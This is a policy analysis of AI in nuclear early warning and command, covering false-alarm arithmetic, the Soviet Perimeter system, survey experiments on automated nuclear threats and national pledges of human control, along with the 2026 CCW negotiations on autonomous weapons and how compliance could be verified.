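Suppose a system examines 1,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one of them for an attack. It also recognises 99 out of 100 real attacks, and the chance of an attack in any given year is one in 1,000. These numbers are invented. On average, the system produces one false alarm a year and 0.00099 real ones (0.001 × 0.99). Only about one in 1,000 of its alarms is therefore real (0.00099 ÷ 1.00099), even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless events correctly.

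The table changes one assumption at a time. In the third row, a second sensor must confirm each alarm. It confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms.

| Invented situation | False alarms per year | Real alarms per year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor in an ordinary year | 1 | 0.00099 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Better software makes a tenth as many false alarms | 0.1 | 0.00099 | About 1 in 100 |
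| A second, independent sensor must confirm | 0.001 | 0.00098 | About 1 in 2 |
| One sensor in a crisis year, when the chance of attack is 10 per cent | 1 | 0.099 | About 1 in 11 |

The second sensor helps far more than the better software, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first, as is also true of extra human reviewers. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from a satellite but not from a radar. If one AI program interpreted the data from both, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and the odds would move back towards those in the first row.

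An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis because an attack is more likely. In the last row, 10 out of 11 alarms are still false, but no president could ignore a 1 in 11 chance of a nuclear attack. The ability to wait is therefore particularly valuable, and that ability depends more on whether the country's weapons would survive an attack than on its software.

### The case for AI in early warning

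The calculation also supports using AI, since the software in the second row removed nine-tenths of the false alarms. Supporters argue that AI can process far more sensor data than people can, and so reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Earlier detection could also give leaders more time to think. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and more reliable, but warns that poorly designed automation can make a warning system harder for its users to understand.

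Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train warning software on simulations, whereas aviation engineers can learn from millions of airliner flights. The simulated attacks might differ from a real one in ways nobody has thought of. Software can learn from plenty of real harmless events, so AI is better suited to recognising a glint of sunlight than to confirming an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI also adds less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

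A more ambitious proposal is to let AI advise leaders on what to do. According to a Lawfare podcast, advocates say AI could list possible actions to help a president make a nearly impossible decision faster. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. He agrees that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. His proposal makes most sense in peacetime, when planners have time to ask a model the same question repeatedly and argue about the answers. Models in the experiments described earlier often gave a different recommendation when asked again, and nobody in a ten-minute conference would have time to check for that.

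AI that improves one country's warning can also frighten another. Shanahan's example is software that reliably locates submarines or mobile missile launchers. A country that could no longer hide these weapons might decide in a crisis that it had to use them first.

### What a human in the loop can't check

A president can have complete authority over a launch and still base the decision on false information. Shanahan thinks it is relatively easy to prohibit automated launch, and worries more about AI in intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems that feed into nuclear decisions indirectly. An image-recognition program like those in Maven might mislabel a convoy as mobile missile launchers. A language model might then repeat the error in a summary, and an analyst might use the summary in an assessment for the president. A person would have been involved at every stage, but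 by the end there might be no one who knew that the claim began as a program's guess.

The Soviet Union had a cruder form of this problem. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, Soviet officials built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. They fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. The program contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the scare was. VRYAN could not launch weapons, and people interpreted its results, but having a human in the loop did not protect against its bias.

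The response options can be as misleading as the warning. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits more creative responses. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. As with the ranked target lists described earlier, a president could reject the listed options but might never learn which others had been left out.

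Shanahan proposes that national security leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI use in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but a label only helps people who have time to act on it. Labels would be more useful in an exercise, where officials could remove the AI-derived claims from a briefing and see whether the recommendation changed.

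### What have governments promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements up to July 2026 and includes none from Israel or North Korea. The table shows which parts of the process these statements cover.

| Who and when | Key words | Informing leaders | Deciding | Carrying out the order |
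|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, 2025 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | Yes | No |
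| China, November 2025 | People have "ultimate responsibility", with "all relevant weapons systems" under human control | No | Probably | Probably |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
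| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | No | Yes | No |

The 2022 paper is the broadest of these commitments because it covers the information leaders receive. The statement by Biden and Xi would allow a machine to detect an attack, recommend a response and transmit the order, as long as a person decided whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement is still the only one of these commitments that the American and Chinese leaders have made to each other.

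The American wording changed slightly in 2026. In 2022 the United States promised human involvement in every action critical to informing the president. In the 2026 report, it promised a human in the loop for informing the president "in all cases". A government could claim to meet the newer promise if an officer read out an assessment produced by software, but the older promise would require people to be involved in each critical step leading to that assessment. There is no evidence that the United States intended this difference, and "involvement" was already a vague word.

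Russia's sentence describes what Russia says it already does. A "decisive role" for people would also leave room for machines to have a substantial role. In December 2024 Russia objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the law does not define them, yet Pakistan supports this phrase. The sentence the Association quotes from China's white paper doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Indian foreign secretary's February statement covered all "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which might include decisions to put forces on alert. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports an October statement that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and uses "should" instead of "will".

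Two governments can also mean different things by "human control." One might require a person to approve each launch, while the other might accept a leader switching on an automatic system beforehand. The Fudan University scholar Tianjiao Jiang has urged the United States and China to agree on a definition for this reason, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

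### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, shows how hard that distinction can be to draw. It was meant to make retaliation possible even if an American first strike killed Soviet leaders before they could order it.

Leaders would activate the system during a crisis. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Former Soviet officers have said that the crew in the bunker could then launch special rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast orders to the surviving missiles.

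Insiders who have described the finished Soviet Perimeter system say it kept people in the bunker, contrary to the legend of a doomsday machine that would destroy the United States without any human decision. Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few insiders, and no government has released a full technical description. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but how it works today is not publicly known.

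Perimeter could have made a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who was confident that the country could retaliate after his death had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In Britain, each prime minister prepares for the same danger by writing letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Both arrangements leave the last step to people, but the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had almost no information except what the system gave them, so an accidental explosion and a failed communications link might have looked to them like the start of a war.

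American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States build an automated response system because new weapons leave leaders too little time. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. The case for an American system is weak as long as US submarines can survive a first strike and receive orders afterwards. Spending money to protect communications with the submarines would reduce the danger without an automatic launcher.

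### Would an automated nuclear threat be more believable?

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could hardly frighten American ones. A government might instead announce an automated system to coerce an opponent. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are normally hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would carry out the threat anyway, unless someone programmed it to consider the consequences.

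Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain with three survey experiments. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound to defend as a NATO ally. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected NATO's attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support the attack.

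The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to read about either an automated threat or one under Putin's personal control. Those who read about the automated threat gave an estimate 12.3 percentage points higher and rated the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

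Participants in that experiment were told that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The second experiment, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, omitted that statement. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. The sample was too small to split into groups, so each member read both versions in random order. They rated the two threats about equally believable, at roughly 39 per cent, but support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may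 have thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

The result for the politicians is weaker than it first appears. Nine per cent of 117 is ten or eleven people, and the table in *Out of the Loop* gives a difference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The politicians had also seen both versions, so they could easily work out what the researchers were comparing. Their estimates changed more when an ambiguous warning became an explicit nuclear threat (from 34.3 to 38.5 per cent) than when the explicit threat became automated (39.1 per cent). A government that wants to frighten a parliament may therefore gain more from making its threat explicit than from automating it.

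All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, including that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that leaders rarely like to give up personal control and that a state could gain by falsely claiming to have automated its weapons. They argue that the threat can still work if the other side thinks there is a reasonable chance it is true. The surveys support this only indirectly, because they didn't vary how certain the intelligence was.

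The imagined system would also be extremely dangerous for Russia. It would have to recognise aircraft and conventional missiles during a war, with many more misleading signals than a satellite picks up over quiet missile fields. A single false alarm could start the nuclear war that the threat was meant to prevent. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems and expect most leaders to reject them. Leaders who are losing a war and already expect to lose power are the most likely to be tempted.

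### Can anyone verify the pledges?

Software in a nuclear command system is at least as hard to inspect as software in a drone. Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to verify, because no state would show its code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it.

Some safeguards are easier to inspect than code. Kimball proposes keeping AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, which an inspector could in principle check by tracing cables. But a nuclear state would be very reluctant to let a rival's inspectors trace its command network, because they would learn exactly what to attack.

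The broader promise to keep people involved in informing leaders is even harder to verify. If AI can affect an intelligence assessment without the people who use it noticing, a government may not know whether it is keeping that promise. To find out, it would first need a record of where AI contributed to the information that reaches its leaders. Kimball calls for independent audits and regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations. Auditors with security clearances could examine systems that foreign inspectors will never see. Rivals would have little reason to believe the published results, but the audits could still find errors that threaten everyone.

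A state that automated its weapons to coerce others would have to announce it, so other states would easily notice a breach of a ban, though the announcement could be a bluff. A secret system built for retaliation, like Perimeter, would be much harder to find. Intelligence agencies might learn of it from an official or an intercepted message. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding agreement, backed by domestic law in each country, because cheating would then carry heavier consequences. Domestic law would also give an officer or engineer ordered to connect the software a legal reason to refuse.

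Governments have done little to put their promises into practice. In December 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution urged nuclear states to publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source, says that no nuclear-armed state supported it. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* said it was unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement. Pravda.Ru also relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control at their meetings in Shenzhen that November. The declaration their leaders issued on 19 November, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing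 nuclear risks but does not mention AI. In that dialogue, each government could at least explain whether its promise of human control applies to the software used to warn its leaders of an attack.

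## What have states agreed about human control?

Most of the promises about nuclear weapons are statements by individual governments, which can withdraw them on their own. States have worked for more than a decade on a common text about autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted a text that calls for some form of human judgement. It creates no new legal duties, and in November the same states failed to agree to turn it into a treaty.

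### How one state can block a text

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Rules on autonomous weapons would need a sixth protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if nobody objects. This is more a habit than a legal requirement. According to the United Nations record, the committee preparing a Review Conference (a meeting held every five years to take stock) recommended a statement in 2001 affirming that the parties had "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never taken a vote. A majority could try to call a vote now, but the outvoted states might leave, and the main reason to negotiate there is that the major military powers take part.

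A government that dislikes a protocol is safer blocking it than declining to join it. Once most countries have renounced a weapon, those that keep it may find it harder to buy components, fight alongside allies and defend its use in public.

### From the first meetings to a shared draft

Diplomats discussed autonomous weapons at informal CCW meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 the parties told it to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether this would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft in 2024 and kept revising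 it. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) doubted that the group would reach consensus and thought treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The group did reach consensus, largely by deleting disputed text, but Liu was right about when negotiations might begin.

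### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

#### The working definition

The definition covers a weapon that, together with its technical components, "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a person operating it. Earlier drafts, including the June version quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), used "can". According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record before the group adopted the text that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A Patriot battery, or a drone whose owner rarely switches on its autonomous mode, would therefore seem to qualify.

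A weapon still meets the definition even if a person set the parameters of its targets. It apparently falls outside it if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a "specific group of targets". The chair gave a particular formation as an example and said that a category or class of targets is not enough. This is very close to the American directive, and it leaves the case of the scattered tanks just as unsettled.

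Software that ranks possible targets falls outside the definition as long as a person approves each target. The text therefore doesn't apply to Maven or Lavender as their users describe them.

#### Prohibitions and regulations

The prohibitions in the expert group's text cover autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Using such weapons was already illegal, so the prohibitions don't outlaw anything an army could lawfully use today. The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but the expert group's text bans neither kind.

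The regulations apply to the remaining weapons and cover legal reviews, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and accountability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records In den Bosch's summary of them at a preparatory meeting the following week. He said that they rest on a requirement that the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances can be understood. An earlier version would have required states to ensure this understanding, but he had softened it on 3 September because understanding is hard to guarantee. A weapon might meet the softer requirement if engineers could understand it, even if the officer who launched it did not.

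#### The passage on human judgement and control

The group agreed that complying with the law requires both control and human judgement. Earlier drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both nouns (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The American and Turkish delegations described the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment", which attaches it only to judgement. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control and judgement directly or indirectly. If so, a programmer's design or a commander's decision to launch could count as control. A British minister told the House of Commons almost the same thing in 2013.

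The draft of 1 September had also spelled out what control involves. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, and users would restrict its targets, area, running time and number of attacks. Only a person could change its targets or mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate it. In den Bosch says that the adopted text still specifies how people exercise control. But Panama complained that the text lacks guidance on applying control in practice, and France said it lacks limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

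The table compares the drafts with the adopted text, as delegates and Human Rights Watch describe it.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", direct or indirect |
| Relevant law | All applicable international law | International humanitarian law only |
| Manufacture and transfer | A separate paragraph | Removed |
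| Design and development | Mentioned | Removed |
| Ethics | Considered alongside the law | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | Removed, though the weapon's use and effects must be understandable |
| Changes to the weapon's mission | By a person only | No agreed limit, according to France |

#### Who asked for the cuts?

Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening session, so the public record doesn't show which delegation asked for which cut.

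The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records in den Bosch's explanation for removing the paragraph on manufacture. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked making existing duties sound optional. He saw no acceptable verb, so he left the subject for future negotiations. He also acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in another paragraph, probably "predictability" and the words next to it, as agreed legal terms. The American delegate said the text had to state existing law accurately and make clear where it went beyond that law, because states belong to different treaties.

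That is a reasonable concern for a lawyer, but acting on it tends to remove anything new. Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording that "must" in the text reflects each state's existing obligations, that control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and that a weapon doesn't need constant direct human control in every phase of its use.

The text would let a commander send a munition into a wood for 40 minutes to hunt rocket launchers. The munition meets the definition, but the text prohibits it only if it cannot be used lawfully. The commander's army would have to review the munition and understand its likely effects. The limits on where and how long it can operate would probably count as control, even if its radio link were jammed.

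### Is existing law enough?

Every major power accepts that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The main dispute is whether that law needs additions.

Austria wants a binding protocol, arguing that each country will otherwise interpret the law in its own way. The law doesn't specify how long before an attack a person may make the judgements it requires, or how large an area one judgement can cover. An army that approves every target and an army that lets a weapon search for targets for a week after a single approval could both claim to comply. Supporters of a treaty also worry about delay. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that waiting could mean being "overtaken by technological developments", as bdnews24 (2026) reported.

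Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but it wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Russia also objects that the law doesn't define "meaningful human control". That is correct, but it is a better reason to write a definition than to leave the phrase out. The CCW's parties wrote a comparable definition in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Their protocol, which Russia joined, defines permanent blindness partly by a score on an eye chart.

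The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient, but it has been more willing than Russia to work out the details. At the preparatory meeting, it asked for a multi-year mandate, with specialist subgroups to study how the law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they implement their obligations. This could clarify a great deal, but each government would decide what to disclose.

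Israel opposed binding rules in November, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). It has long argued that existing law is adequate and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. India wants the group to have enough time to continue deliberating. It says that states face different security conditions, that rules should not stigmatise a technology or obstruct legitimate research, and that nobody should create a parallel set of rules elsewhere.

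China's position is harder to classify. It told the preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW, and since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But a 2022 Chinese paper describes the "unacceptable" kind as one that nobody can stop once it starts, that kills indiscriminately, and that learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a ban on this basis would allow almost every autonomous drone now under development, because most have an off switch or a time limit.

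Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), or about 55 per cent of its membership. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one party could still block negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners wanted the negotiations finished in a year, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) shows. About a dozen states supported that deadline, while a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028.

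*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold is critical of the outcome, and much of the bargaining was private, but he quotes the successive drafts.

| When | Proposed task for the expert group | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mostly specify and codify existing law |
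| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | Only part of it would be binding |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No presumption of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
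| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority made the concessions because otherwise there would probably have been no mandate.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it appears to. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. Losing the word "protocol" and the reference to prohibitions was more serious, because without them the wording Løvold quotes doesn't require the group to draft any new rules.

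Anews reports that the group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, because the states that refused a treaty in November can refuse it again in 2028, but they have now accepted that the group's task is to produce an instrument. In September, Russia had wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

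### Commitments outside the CCW

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and they pass by vote, so no single state can block them. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has passed one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In favour were 164 states in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. India voted against the first, preferring to keep the subject in the CCW. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The 2025 resolution reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with international humanitarian law, but also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. In 2026, the states in favour supported negotiating an "instrument", a word that doesn't commit them to a treaty. This helps explain why only about 100 states backed binding rules in Geneva a few weeks later.

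The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. Russia, China and India have not. The declaration covers military AI generally, including decision support. Endorsing states agree that they should test their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and train users to guard against automation bias. These commitments address the problems with Maven more directly than the CCW text does, but they are voluntary, and no outside body checks whether states honour them.

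A series of summits on responsible military AI has addressed the same issues, but the group of states endorsing the results has changed. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number accepted a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China both declined. Support fell as the texts became more specific, though the change of government in Washington probably mattered as well.

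American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The nuclear statement that the two countries' leaders made that November is still their only joint public commitment on military AI.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | New legal duty | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW elements, September 2026 | CCW parties, by consensus | None | No, if a person approves each target |
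| CCW mandate, November 2026 | CCW parties, by consensus | None; sets up two years of talks | Not on the current definition |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | 156 to 164 states in committee | None | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states | None | Yes |
| Summit texts, 2023 to 2026 | About 60 states, later 35 | None | Yes |

The commitments that cover decision support are therefore those the fewest states have accepted. States are not negotiating binding international rules for targeting software, although it has influenced far more strikes than confirmed autonomous weapons have.

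### How could anyone check?

Inspecting drones would prove little, because as soon as the inspectors leave, the owner can change the setting that requires a person's approval. Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in the September text requires anyone to share source code or training data.

The CCW definition depends on what a weapon can do, so investigators could often apply it by examining wreckage. But many ordinary drones will soon carry the necessary camera and software, so investigators will learn little from capability alone about which armies delegate the decision. To apply a rule about how people use a weapon, they would need evidence of how it was used.

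That evidence would have to come from records like the ones Senator Kelly's bill would require. If they showed when each target appeared on the screen and when the operator approved it, investigators could tell whether an approval took ten minutes or two seconds. To discourage later editing, an army could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. If civilians died, the army would show the relevant record to an agreed investigator, who could check it against the fingerprint without seeing the others.

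This would expose changes made after the fact, but not records that were false from the start. It would also work worst where people have the least control. A drone that attacks without a radio link sends back no record, and any record on board is usually destroyed with the drone. Investigators would have only the launch order, which states the permitted targets, area and duration.

Limits on area and duration are still the easiest to check, because other people can see where and when a drone attacks. If an order allows a drone to operate for 40 minutes within a ten-kilometre square, and it destroys a lorry three hours later in the next valley, a witness with a phone can help to prove the violation. This is a strong practical reason to include such limits in any future agreement, and the September draft had listed them among the components of control.

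When AI supports a decision, the records are almost the only evidence of its role, because a strike recommended by Maven looks the same from the ground as one planned without AI. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed and India supports might at least show what records armies keep.

### A treaty without the major powers, or a weaker text with them?

Løvold thinks that states serious about regulating these weapons will now have to do so outside the CCW. States went outside the CCW to ban landmines. In 1996 its parties agreed on new restrictions on the mines but not a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write a treaty banning them, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. States can also go through the UN General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked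 a treaty on the arms trade in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined the mine ban, and they would probably stay out of a strict treaty on autonomous weapons too. Such a treaty would still restrain its members, some of which make components or host allied forces, and it could influence buyers elsewhere. But stigma works best against weapons people can recognise. A photograph can show a landmine, but it can't show whether anyone approved a drone's target. Drones that keep working under jamming would also be harder for armies to give up than mines were. Even the mine ban has weakened, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because of the danger from Russia.

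A text that the major powers accept would apply to the armies most likely to use these weapons. It could set shared definitions, establish regular exchanges on legal reviews and make it awkward for a government to deny that it needs any human judgement. However, a text that only repeats existing law could make things worse, because an army could cite it to defend a badly supervised weapon.

The landmine case suggests that states don't have to choose between a strict treaty and a weaker one. The weaker protocol, agreed in 1996, requires, among other things, that mines scattered from aircraft destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted it. The protocol and the stricter treaty have existed side by side since, and each binds some countries that the other doesn't.

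Supporters of a treaty could do the same by drafting one now while still attending the expert group. Not all of them would. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them elsewhere. Russia also objected, calling discussion in other forums counterproductive. If Russia left the group in protest, the loss would be real but limited, because it has so far used its place there to prevent new rules. If the group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, its members would already have a draft with limits on time, area and targets. If it doesn't, the willing states could sign the draft as a separate treaty without waiting for another mandate.
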